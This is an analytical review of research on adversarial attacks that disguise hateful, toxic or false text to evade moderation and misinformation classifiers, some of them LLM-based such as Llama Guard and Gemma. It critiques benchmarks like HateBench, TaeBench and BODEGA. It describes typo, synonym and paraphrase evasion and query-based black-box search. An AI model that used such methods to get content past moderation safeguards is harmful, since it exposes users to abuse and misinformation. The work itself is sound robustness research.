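### What the toolkits standardised

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack because they found published attacks hard to compare. Teams had tested them on different texts and models, some had not released their code, and papers left out small details needed for replication.

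The toolkit describes every attack with the same four parts. A goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded, constraints limit the permitted edits, a transformation proposes changes, and a search method selects which changes to try next. TextFooler, a well-known word-level attack, succeeds when the classifier's label changes. It ranks the words by how much each affects the score, then replaces them in that order with words of similar meaning. Its constraints require each new word to be the same part of speech and the new sentence to stay close to the original by an automatic measure. In one example, TextFooler changed "perfect" to "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier's prediction went from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

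Morris and colleagues had 16 attacks in this form, so they could rerun several and compare the results with those in the original papers. Some success rates matched closely, but others did not.

| Attack | Classifier and data | Original paper | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM, IMDB film reviews | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE | LSTM, IMDB film reviews | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| BAE | BERT, shorter film reviews | 48.3% | 61.5% |
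| Particle swarm | BERT, sentence pairs | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler | BERT, news topics | 86.7% | 79.5% |

Morris and colleagues can explain several of the gaps. Their version of the genetic algorithm, which breeds altered texts over many generations, has stricter rules about whether a new word fits its context. It changed 4% of the words in successful attacks, against 14.7% in the original. The particle swarm attack had a longer list of synonyms. For BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements, the LSTM in the original paper started from word vectors that made it harder to fool with synonyms. That cannot explain the rise on BERT, which doesn't use those vectors.

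The same attack's success rate varies with the model and the data. In TextAttack's tests on BERT, DeepWordBug succeeded against 61% of news items and 81% of short film reviews. TextFooler succeeded against 95% of news items when the model was an LSTM and 80% when it was BERT.

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, offered 15 attacks and a looser design that could also hold sentence-level attacks, which TextAttack's framework did not suit. They also standardised a longer list of measurements. Besides the success rate, OpenAttack can report the share of words changed, the similarity of the two texts, grammatical errors, fluency, the number of queries and the running time. (The BODEGA score, a later measure for misinformation classifiers, combines several such quantities into one number.)

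Both teams attacked BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, so their results ought to agree.

| Attack | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95% | 90% |
| Particle swarm | 91% | 82% |
| DeepWordBug | 81% | 46% |
| BAE | 67% | 77% |
| Genetic algorithm | 47% | 36% |

DeepWordBug has a higher success rate than BAE in TextAttack, but its rate is 31 points lower than BAE's in OpenAttack. Dividing by different totals can explain only a little of this. OpenAttack's BERT classified 90.3% of the texts correctly, so even if Zeng and colleagues divided by all texts, counting only the correctly classified ones would raise DeepWordBug's rate from 46% to 51%. The settings are a more likely cause. For example, BAE can insert words as well as replace them in OpenAttack, but can only replace them in TextAttack.

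The toolkits therefore made attacks easy to run but did not make their results comparable. "We used DeepWordBug" does not specify the attack unless the paper also names the toolkit, the version and the settings. Researchers still choose the dataset, the model, the threshold and the seeds, and neither toolkit can confirm that an altered text keeps its label. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a system for Tibetan, notes that the two toolkits support only English and Chinese.

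Researchers also choose how many queries an attack can make. OpenAttack has an optional limit, but sets none by default. Without a limit, an attacker can keep trying new versions of a post until one gets past the classifier or the method runs out of options. On a real platform, a user who submitted hundreds of near-identical posts would probably be noticed before then.

### HateBench

A study of hate speech classifiers that a second team later repeated shows how much these choices matter. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran five attacks on three classifiers, using 120 hateful texts written by language models. The classifiers were Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model at the time, and TweetHate, which anyone can download. DeepWordBug introduced typos, PWWS and TextFooler replaced words, TextBugger did both, and in the fifth attack a language model paraphrased the whole text.

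TextFooler succeeded on about 97% of texts against each classifier. Against Perspective, it needed an average of 329 queries per text, and PWWS needed 504. Paraphrasing needed only 19 and succeeded 82% of the time, though many of the rewritten texts were no longer hateful. The attacks also relied on the classifier's score after each query, which a platform's users do not see. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can see the scores and make many queries.

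Shen and colleagues used only seeds that all three classifiers flagged. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it leaves out the hateful texts that at least one classifier misses even without an attack, so the results can't show what share of all hateful texts would get through.

A stricter version of TextFooler, which could not change words naming an identity group, had a success rate of 85% against Perspective instead of 97%. Its success rates against the other two classifiers were only about two points lower than the unrestricted version's. The three published rates for the stricter version don't correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 120 or any total close to 120, so they probably come from a smaller set of seeds.

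### Thresholds that the paper left out

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and found that the original paper had not stated its thresholds. The original paper's formula for a successful attack depends on which label the classifier gives the higher probability, which for two labels means a threshold of 0.5. The code used 0.5 for TweetHate, but 0.356 for Perspective and 0.37 for OpenAI's model.

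In the invented example from the start, changing "idiot" to "id1ot" lowered a comment's score from 0.83 to 0.41. The attack succeeds if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.37, it fails and the attacker has to make another change.

For the study's comparison of classifiers on unaltered texts, Becker and colleagues contacted the original team and worked out the thresholds from its released files, looking for each classifier's lowest score that had counted as hate and highest score that had not. They then chose their own thresholds to give the best F1. F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.81 for one version of Detoxify and fell from 0.76 to 0.72 for a classifier trained on HateXplain. With the new thresholds, nearly every classifier also wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. This problem disappeared when the researchers went back to the original results, so they blamed the new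 thresholds.

### The choice of seeds

Becker and colleagues also found that Shen and colleagues had selected seeds for the attack tests with a threshold of 0.055 for OpenAI's model but scored the attacks with 0.37. Six of the 120 seeds therefore counted as "not hateful" before any attack. Becker and colleagues suggest that this inflated the success rates.

The published figures suggest that the original team left the six out instead of counting them as successes. DeepWordBug's rate against OpenAI's model was 72.8%, which is 83 out of 114 and can't be any whole number out of 120. The other four rates also fit 114. Counting the six as successes would have raised DeepWordBug's rate only slightly, to 74.2% (89 out of 120).

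Becker and colleagues tested the influence of the seeds directly. They first reran the attacks on the original 120 texts, then drew 120 new ones at random from the same collection. These are the success rates for the two classifiers that both teams attacked.

| Attack | Perspective: original | Perspective: same seeds | Perspective: new seeds | TweetHate: original | TweetHate: same seeds | TweetHate: new seeds |
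|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% | 77% | 72% | 76% | 77% | 67% |
| TextBugger | 85% | 87% | 77% | 78% | 78% | 69% |
| PWWS | 93% | 93% | 84% | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 97% | 97% | 88% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Stricter TextFooler | 85% | 86% | 77% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Paraphrase | 82% | 85% | 80% | 83% | 88% | 80% |

Most rates barely moved when the attacks were rerun on the same seeds. The largest change, five points, was for paraphrasing, which depends on what a language model happens to generate. With new seeds, the rates were on average 6.2 points lower than in the rerun. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order).

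Becker and colleagues write that the average fall of 6.2 points was for TweetHate and OpenAI's model, but the figures in their tables give that average for TweetHate and Perspective. The fall for OpenAI's newer model was about two points. Perspective and TweetHate had no threshold mismatch, so a mismatch can't explain their falls. The six doubtful seeds may explain part of the fall if they were milder texts that were easier to get past every classifier, but six texts out of 120 can change a rate by at most five points, and the rates for Perspective fell by nearly eight.

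The original seeds also underrepresented texts that the language models had produced under one type of prompt. These texts made up 95% of the pool but only 83% of the seeds, a gap too large to be chance. This could explain only part of the fall, because even if every attack had succeeded on the other, overrepresented texts, the average rate would have risen by only two or three points.

### How much can 120 texts tell?

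Chance could account for much of the rest. When an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen texts, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.8 and n = 120, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 120) ≈ 0.07, or about seven points either way. A measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 73% to 87%. The difference between the rates from two separate samples of 120 has a margin of about ten points. Reducing the margin for a single rate to two points would require about 1,500 texts.

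Becker and colleagues report that the fall was statistically significant (p = 0.0012). However, their test treats the 12 combinations of attack and classifier as independent evidence, although all 12 used the same two sets of texts. If the first set happened to contain more texts that were easy to disguise, most of the 12 rates would fall together when the set changed.

Attacks on the same seeds face the same easy and difficult texts, so chance in choosing the seeds affects all their success rates in a similar way. This helps explain why the ranking survived. It also makes a comparison between attacks on shared seeds more reliable than either success rate alone. Small differences still mean little. PWWS and TextFooler scored 93% and 97% against Perspective, a difference of four texts.

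### A replaced model and an automatic annotator

Becker and colleagues couldn't repeat the attacks on OpenAI's original model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They attacked its successor, omni-Moderation, and concluded that it was slightly more robust. On the original seeds, five of the six attacks succeeded less often against the successor, and the average success rate across all six was 4.2 points lower. Most of that drop comes from the stricter TextFooler, whose success rate fell from 96% to 83%, and the 96% is one of the rates that probably came from fewer seeds. Without that attack, the average drop is 2.5 points.

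The researchers also kept the old threshold of 0.37 for the new model. Two models can distribute their scores differently between 0 and 1, so a lower attack success rate may only mean that the new model gives higher scores to everything. A fairer test would set each model's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless texts, then run the attacks.

Finally, Becker and colleagues built a new collection of 10,953 machine-written texts. That was too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI. On the original HateBench texts, its labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. It wrongly labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. People also checked 900 of the new texts and judged that about one in five of those GPT-5-mini had labelled hateful were not.

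An error like this can distort the results of an attack test. If a harmless text becomes a seed and an altered version gets past the classifier, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier was right. The three classifiers also had to flag each seed, which should have removed some of these texts.

The automatic labels may also have affected the comparison of classifiers. On the original texts, with human labels, TweetHate narrowly beat omni-Moderation, with an F1 of 0.844 against 0.838. On the new texts, with automatic labels, omni-Moderation beat TweetHate by 0.891 to 0.824. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI made both omni-Moderation and the model that supplied the labels.

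In attacks on 120 seeds from the new collection, DeepWordBug's success rate against Perspective was one percentage point higher than in the original study, while TextBugger's against TweetHate fell from 78% to 66%. The labels, the sample of seeds and the language models that wrote the texts had all changed, so the results can't show which change was responsible for the differences.

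## Does an altered post still mean the same thing?

An attack program records a success as soon as the classifier changes its decision, even if the edit has also removed the insult. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changed "Because Sword is an imbecile!" to "Because Sword is an knucklehead!" The grammar is slightly off, but the comment is still an insult, so the alteration is valid. In another of the paper's examples, an attack changed "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" to "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The edited comment got past the classifier because it had become a compliment.

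Attack programs can easily change a post's meaning, because they search for any edit that lowers the toxicity score, and removing the insult from a comment reliably does that. A better classifier may make this problem worse. Fewer posts that are still toxic will fool it, so a larger share of the attacks counted as successes will be posts that are no longer toxic.

Researchers try to prevent this by allowing only synonyms, but the programs are bad at finding them. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. PWWS ignores which sense the writer meant. WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", for example, but only "commend" fits a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced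 in news items, 20% got a synonym with the right sense and 75% got one with the wrong sense. TextFooler instead looks for words with similar word vectors. On average, a list of 30 candidates found this way contained just over one word that was a synonym in any sense.

These figures concern meaning, and a text's meaning can change while its label stays the same. Replacing "idiot" with "clown" in an insult changes the meaning, but the result is still an insult. People have to read the altered texts to find out how often the label changes.

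### Early checks by human readers

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether altered reviews kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by the genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also detected new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

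The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits until people, on average, agreed or very nearly agreed that the meaning had survived. Its success rate on three sets of reviews fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Strict automatic limits also block many harmless replacements, so more than 5–14% of the original attacks may have been valid.

A year later, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE* from GLUE, a popular collection of English language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Five crowd workers read each machine-altered text that had passed the automatic filters. The team kept a text only if at least four workers agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Together, the filters and the workers' check cut TextFooler's success rate on the sentiment task from 95% to 9%.

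Invalid adversarial texts are a serious problem, but their share is much smaller than the 90% often cited from the AdvGLUE benchmark. Wang and colleagues do say that around 90% of the texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the texts, either because they failed to fool two other models or because too many words had changed. Of the texts that people read, 20–30% had lost their original label, and annotators disagreed too much about another 30–40% for them to count as valid.

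AdvGLUE also suggests that typos preserve labels better than word substitutions do. On the sentiment task, the annotators' agreement before filtering was 0.50 for texts from TextBugger, which supplied the typos, and 0.20 for texts from TextFooler, which substituted words. A reader can work out that "id1ot" was "idiot", but can't recover a word that the attack has replaced.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey, in which 378 people read short reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. The readers gave the correct label to 72% of the altered texts and 89% of the unaltered ones, so some disagreement has nothing to do with the attack. Results varied widely between attacks. Readers labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, but only 55% of those from BAE and from CLARE, where guessing would have given about 50%. BAE and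 CLARE both use a language model to choose words.

The readers also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical where people read the results. This objection is fair for a phishing email, which has to look genuine, but weaker for abuse on social media, since the target of "You are an id1ot" can see that someone altered the word and still feel insulted. Morris and colleagues argue that whether a text must look unaltered depends on the situation. Altered texts in a moderation benchmark should still fit their original labels, but they can look odd.

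### How TaeBench filtered its examples

The three studies above mostly used reviews and general language tasks. Zhu and colleagues at Amazon applied similar checks to toxic comments. Twenty of their 25 attack settings were variants of ToxicTrap, an attack designed for toxicity classifiers. The other five were adapted from DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS, TextFooler and A2T, another word-level attack. The attacks altered toxic comments from Jigsaw's 2018 Wikipedia dataset and tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

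The team attacked three small classifiers that it had trained itself, planning to use the results as transfer attacks on other systems. Running just the ToxicTrap variants against one classifier took about 30 hours, so a ready-made collection saves other researchers a lot of computing. The attacks produced 936,742 altered texts, which then went through four automatic filters:

- The first filter removed exact duplicates.
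- LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, removed texts with poor grammar.
- A classifier trained on about 2,400 human judgements removed texts that didn't look like something a person would write.
- Two language models judged whether each text was still toxic, and the team kept it only if both said yes. One was a version of RoBERTa trained on human labels, and the other was Mistral 7B, which received five examples in its instructions.

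To measure the effect, three annotators assessed the toxicity of a random sample of 200 texts from each stage, and three assessed their naturalness. A fourth person settled disagreements.

| Stage | Texts removed | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw examples | – | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates | 461,494 | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
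| Grammar | 50,200 | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness | 23,266 | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity | 137,110 | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

TaeBench kept only 28% of the raw examples, but nearly half were duplicates, so the low percentage is weak evidence about their quality. The grammar filter removed 50,000 texts without a noticeable effect on either human measure. Only the toxicity filter clearly raised the share of toxic texts. With 200 texts per sample, the rise from 88.5% to 94.2% is barely larger than chance could explain, and the rise in naturalness could be due to chance.

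The toxicity filter also removed many texts that were still toxic. By the human estimates, about 353,000 of the 401,782 texts that reached it were toxic, as were about 249,000 of the 264,672 that passed. It therefore removed roughly 104,000 texts that were still toxic and 33,000 that had lost their toxicity, which means about three quarters of the removed texts were toxic. Sampling error makes that share uncertain, but it was very probably more than half.

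TaeBench's filter dropped any text that either language model labeled harmless, including insults disguised well enough to be mislabeled. The benchmark has therefore probably lost many of its hardest examples, and the rest may be too easy a test for newer classifiers built on similar language models.

The 88.5% figure may understate how well the attacks preserved labels. The annotators judged only the altered texts, so nobody knows how many of the seeds they would have called toxic. They also followed a new definition, under which even a request for advice about sex counted as toxic. Some of the remaining 11.5% may come from seeds whose labels were already doubtful.

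### Correcting the success rate

In the earlier example, a classifier caught 800 toxic posts and an attack got 600 of them through, for a success rate of 75%. Let v be the share of those 600 posts that are still toxic. The corrected rate is

valid success rate = v × S / C.

If 88.5% of the 600 successes are valid, as in TaeBench's raw examples, the rate falls to 531/800, or about 66%. If 72% are valid, matching the share of altered reviews that readers labelled correctly in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, the rate is 54%.

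The corrected figure could be slightly too low. Most attack programs stop at the first text that fools the classifier, so the program might have found a valid alteration for some of the 69 invalid posts if it had kept searching.

The correction can be far larger when a language model rewrites the whole text. In *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two language models rewrote false claims to get them past programs that check claims against evidence. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, when the evidence gave 2007. Mistral 7B changed the year to 2007, so the program stopped rejecting the claim, and the usual method counted this as a successful attack.

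In the most extreme case, Mistral's rewrites of 375 false claims succeeded 294 times (78.4%) by the usual measure, but only once (0.27%) when the original claim had to survive. A large drop is unsurprising, because this attack worked by removing or weakening details. With a different style of rewriting, the stricter measure also reversed the ranking of the two models. Mistral's rewrites fooled a BERT-based classifier 90% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4.1's. When only rewrites that preserved the claim counted as successes, GPT-4.1's rate was 52% and Mistral's was 15%.

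### Why a benchmark needs harmless texts

Zhu and colleagues tested four moderation systems on TaeBench: Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service at the time, the original Llama Guard, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety rules to chatbots, which they ran with GPT-3.5. All four are now old, but the results show what goes wrong when researchers report only one kind of error.

The team also made benign controls by running the attacks in reverse, altering harmless texts until one of their small classifiers labeled them toxic. After filtering, they added the texts that were still harmless to an extended collection called TaeBench+. The table shows the share of altered toxic texts that each system missed and the share of altered harmless texts that it flagged.

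| System | Toxic Wikipedia comments missed | Toxic tweets missed | Harmless Wikipedia comments flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36% | 36% | 81% | 2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 22% | 36% | 33% | 2% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 9% | 7% | 60% | 50% |
| Number of texts | 38,539 | 15,989 | 1,575 | 126 |

NeMo Guardrails flagged most of the Wikipedia comments whether they were toxic or not, while Llama Guard flagged few of either kind. NeMo Guardrails' excellent score on the toxic texts and Llama Guard's very low one may therefore reflect how readily each system flags any text. If the test included only toxic texts, a program that flagged everything would beat all four systems. Its balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless texts equal weight, would be only 50%. On the Wikipedia comments, OpenAI's service has a balanced accuracy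 of 72%, NeMo Guardrails 65%, Llama Guard 60% and Detoxify 41%.

Quoting one error rate alone also leads to mistakes in later papers. The review *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) cites TaeBench for success rates above 77% "against both open-source and commercial APIs". Only Llama Guard, which anyone can download, had a rate that high, and only on the Wikipedia comments. OpenAI's commercial service missed 22% of the comments and 36% of the tweets.

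Commercial moderation services make both kinds of error even on texts nobody has altered to fool them. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five such services. All five missed too much hate speech that relied on hints instead of slurs. They also wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate speech, and slurs that members of the targeted group used about themselves.

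TaeBench's harmless texts, however, are a weak part of the collection. Only 4,193 of 102,667 raw examples survived the filters, and 1,701 of those went into the test sets. Detoxify's 2% is three of the 126 harmless tweets. Zhu and colleagues report no human check of the harmless texts, so some may be toxic. The texts are also unusually difficult because the team chose ones that had fooled a classifier, so NeMo Guardrails would not necessarily flag 60% of ordinary harmless comments. Detoxify's 81% may be high because Detoxify and two of the three small classifiers learned from Jigsaw data and may share the same mistakes.

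The misses on toxic texts also need to be compared with how often each system missed unaltered toxic seeds. Zhu and colleagues give these figures for three of the four systems.

| System | Wikipedia: unaltered, then altered | Tweets: unaltered, then altered |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9%, then 36% | 18%, then 36% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24%, then 22% | 25%, then 36% |
| Llama Guard | 44%, then 77% | 27%, then 67% |

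Llama Guard already missed 44% of the toxic Wikipedia comments before any attack, perhaps because its policy doesn't cover mere rudeness. So when Zhu and colleagues call its 77% an "attack success rate", they attribute many failures to the attacks that the attacks didn't cause. OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer altered comments than unaltered ones, but probably not because the disguises helped it. The two sets are not directly comparable, since the altered set contains only seeds that one of the small classifiers had recognised as toxic, and a single seed can appear in many versions.

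### Training on altered texts

Zhu and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on Jigsaw's comments together with different sets of altered texts.

| Added to DistilBERT's training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 56% | 81.4% |
| Unfiltered examples | 17% | 76% | 79.2% |
| TaeBench | 15% | 75% | 80.4% |
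| TaeBench+ | 13% | 66% | 81.9% |
| TaeBench+ with extra copies of the harmless texts | 16% | 53% | 82.0% |

Training on TaeBench cut the miss rate from 75% to 15%, but the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 56% to 75%. The training data included thousands of strangely altered texts, all labelled toxic, so the model could treat strangeness as a sign of abuse. F1 on ordinary comments fell by only one percentage point, so a team that checked only F1 and the miss rate would not have noticed the extra false positives. Adding altered harmless texts in larger numbers removed them and kept nearly all of the reduction in misses.

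Detoxify showed the same pattern. After training on TaeBench, its misses fell from 54% to 23%, but its false positives rose from 2% to 23%. With the balanced set, false positives dropped to 4%. These false positive rates correspond to 2, 29 and 5 texts out of 126, so they seem to come from the small set of tweets.

The careful filtering made little difference here. The same number of unfiltered examples worked almost as well as TaeBench for DistilBERT and very slightly better for Detoxify. Zhu and colleagues write that training helped "even against unseen attacks", but the training and test examples came from the same collection of 25 attack settings. The experiment therefore shows only that a model can learn to resist familiar types of disguise applied to new comments.

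### Automatic filters make mistakes too

People are slow and expensive, so most researchers leave checking to software. The common tools are much less reliable than their wide use suggests. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct sentences and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form. The grammar checker LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. They also tested the kind of sentence similarity measure that TextFooler uses. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as little as replacing them with synonyms, so no threshold could separate the two. In Cen and colleagues' tests, a similarity filter lowered one of GPT-4.1's success rates only from 41.1% to 40.3%, even though just 2.1% of the attacks were valid.

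An attack can also exploit the errors that a grammar filter misses. Morris and colleagues built LanguageTool into their stricter version of TextFooler, so the program could use only edits that LanguageTool accepted. Chiang and Lee found that many of the resulting texts contained wrong verb forms, which LanguageTool tends to miss.

Using a language model as the filter doesn't remove this risk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several language models' judgements with 6,642 human judgements of whether an attacked chatbot had produced harmful text. On average, the models did only slightly better than chance, and much of some attacks' apparent success came from the judges' mistakes. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already classified as harmful. But an attack that generates thousands of answers and keeps those a judge accepts will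 also collect that judge's errors.

Automatic checking is also circular, because a program that could always tell whether an altered post was still abusive would be the classifier that platforms want in the first place. But a filter, unlike a moderation system, can compare the altered text with the seed. TaeBench showed Mistral only the altered text. Cen and colleagues made the comparison by breaking the original claim into separate facts and checking whether each one survived in the rewrite. Their program's judgments matched people's on 87.5% of 400 pairs, though about one in five of the rewrites it accepted were invalid.

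To estimate a success rate, researchers can have people read a random sample of the successful attacks and scale the result, without needing a perfect filter or a human label for every text. In the example with 600 flipped posts, reading 200 would put the valid success rate at about 66%, give or take three percentage points. If researchers also use a filter to build a collection, people should read a sample of the texts it rejects, since those may include the disguises that work best.

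## What did a shared benchmark for misinformation classifiers show?

In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) reported that almost every study of attacks on misinformation classifiers had used a different dataset, classifier and attack. They built BODEGA, a free software package with a fixed set of texts, downloadable classifiers and one formula for scoring attacks. Six teams competed on an extended version in 2024, so their results can be compared directly. But people who read a sample of the altered texts ranked the teams in almost exactly the opposite order to the automatic score.

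### Four tasks

BODEGA reuses four existing datasets and reduces the labels in each to "credible" and "non-credible".

| Task | Texts | A text is non-credible if | Training texts | Texts to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | News articles | Its publisher is strongly partisan | 60,235 | 400 |
| Propaganda | Sentences from newspaper articles | It contains a propaganda technique | 12,675 | 416 |
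| Fact-checking | Claims with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 172,763 | 405 |
| Rumours | Twitter threads | The first post is a rumour | 8,694 | 415 |

The news articles come from a 2019 competition. Journalists from BuzzFeed and the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated whole publishers, not single articles, so even a weather report from a partisan site counts as non-credible. For the propaganda task, professional annotators marked 14 techniques, such as flag-waving and name-calling, in 371 articles. The fact-checking claims come from FEVER, a large collection of one-sentence claims paired with passages from Wikipedia.

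The rumour threads concern six news events. All the threads about the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* are in the test data, so a classifier can't do well just by memorising the topics it was trained on. The rumour task is the only one of the four that uses social media posts.

Przybyła and colleagues trained four classifiers for each task: a BiLSTM (an LSTM that processes a text in both directions), BERT, and the two- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma. On unaltered texts, F1 for fact-checking ranged from 0.75 for the BiLSTM to 0.97 for the larger Gemma. Detecting propaganda was much harder, with F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.68.

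Like most black-box attackers in research papers, the attacker in BODEGA sees the classifier's score. It can make as many queries as it likes and change any part of the input, including the Wikipedia evidence in the fact-checking task and other people's replies in the rumour task. Przybyła and colleagues defend allowing these edits by pointing out that people do vandalise Wikipedia and post replies from anonymous accounts. But few users who want to get a false claim past a filter could also edit the evidence used to check it.

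### How the score works

Each altered text gets a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × meaning similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changes its decision and 0 if it doesn't. Meaning similarity comes from BLEURT, a language model that researchers trained to estimate how closely one sentence matches the meaning of another. Character similarity depends on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

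character similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

One of the propaganda sentences begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to describe the Trump administration as firm with Russia. The BiLSTM classified it as propaganda with 95% confidence. BERT-ATTACK, a word-level attack that uses BERT to generate replacement words, tried 26 versions before it found one that changed the classification. It replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the BiLSTM classified the new sentence as not propaganda, with 55% confidence.

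Confusion is therefore 1. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits and the sentence has 131 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131 ≈ 0.95. Przybyła and colleagues don't give the meaning similarity for this sentence, but if it were 0.80, the score would be

1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The score would be 0 if the classifier had not changed its decision, however similar the two texts were. The edit changes the meaning slightly, since the "hysteria" is now a reason for the writer's conclusion instead of an obstacle to it. But the loaded word remains, so the sentence's correct label is the same.

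An attack's overall score is its average over all the texts it was given. Because the formula multiplies the three parts, an attack that badly damages the text scores low even if it changes the classifier's decision. One paraphrasing program changed the classifiers' decisions on 82% of the news articles, but its rewrites had so little in common with the originals that its score was 0.00. DeepWordBug, which changes single characters, left the articles almost intact but changed only 33% of the decisions, for a score of 0.25. BERT-ATTACK had the highest score of the eight attacks on every task except propaganda, where a genetic algorithm scored slightly higher.

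In BODEGA's standard test, any change in the classifier's decision counts, even from wrong to right. The BiLSTM misjudged many unaltered propaganda sentences, and an attack that corrects one of these mistakes counts as much as one that causes a new mistake. The average confusion is therefore not the same as the attack success rate, which covers only texts that the classifier first judged correctly. BODEGA also has a targeted version, which is limited to non-credible texts that the classifier caught and is closer to what someone trying to evade moderation would want.

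### Are larger models easier to fool?

Przybyła and colleagues report that modern language models are often more vulnerable than smaller, older ones, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT in the targeted test. The table gives the score of the best attack on each classifier, so a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
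|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B (0.52) than against BERT (0.41). On biased news, the best attack scored 46% lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT. The averages over the four tasks were close, at 0.45 for Gemma 7B and 0.47 for BERT. In the standard test, Gemma 7B was harder to attack than BERT on news and propaganda, easier on fact-checking, and about the same on rumours.

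Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. If the propaganda test set has the same share of propaganda as the whole dataset, it contains about 120 propaganda sentences, and the targeted test uses only the ones the classifier caught. A difference between 0.50 and 0.53 on so few sentences could easily be chance.

In tests by Przybyła and colleagues, going from BERT to a model many times its size did not reliably make a classifier harder to fool. They suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where people try to evade a classifier, but their results don't support that as general advice, because the smallest model, the BiLSTM, was the most vulnerable on all four tasks.

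### The 2024 contest

CLEF, a European conference that organises shared evaluations of language software, runs CheckThat!, an annual set of fact-checking contests. One of the 2024 contests, InCrediblAE, used BODEGA. The organisers describe the contest in Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*.

The organisers added a fifth domain, tweets about COVID-19, in which a tweet counts as misinformation if it supports a known false claim. Teams attacked a BiLSTM, BERT and a third classifier that the organisers kept secret until a week before the deadline. The third classifier was RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. To try to make it more robust, the organisers ran BERT-ATTACK on the training texts, then trained RoBERTa on the successful alterations along with the originals.

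The organisers scored 53,544 altered texts. The five domains have 2,231 texts to attack, and

2,231 texts × 3 classifiers × 8 attacks = 53,544,

so the total includes two older attacks that the organisers ran for reference, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug. The six teams produced 40,158 of the altered texts. The final ranking used the average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of domain and classifier.

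| Team or reference attack | What it mainly changes | Average BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.75 |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.71 |
| TurQUaz | Characters | 0.49 |
| Palöri | Words | 0.48 |
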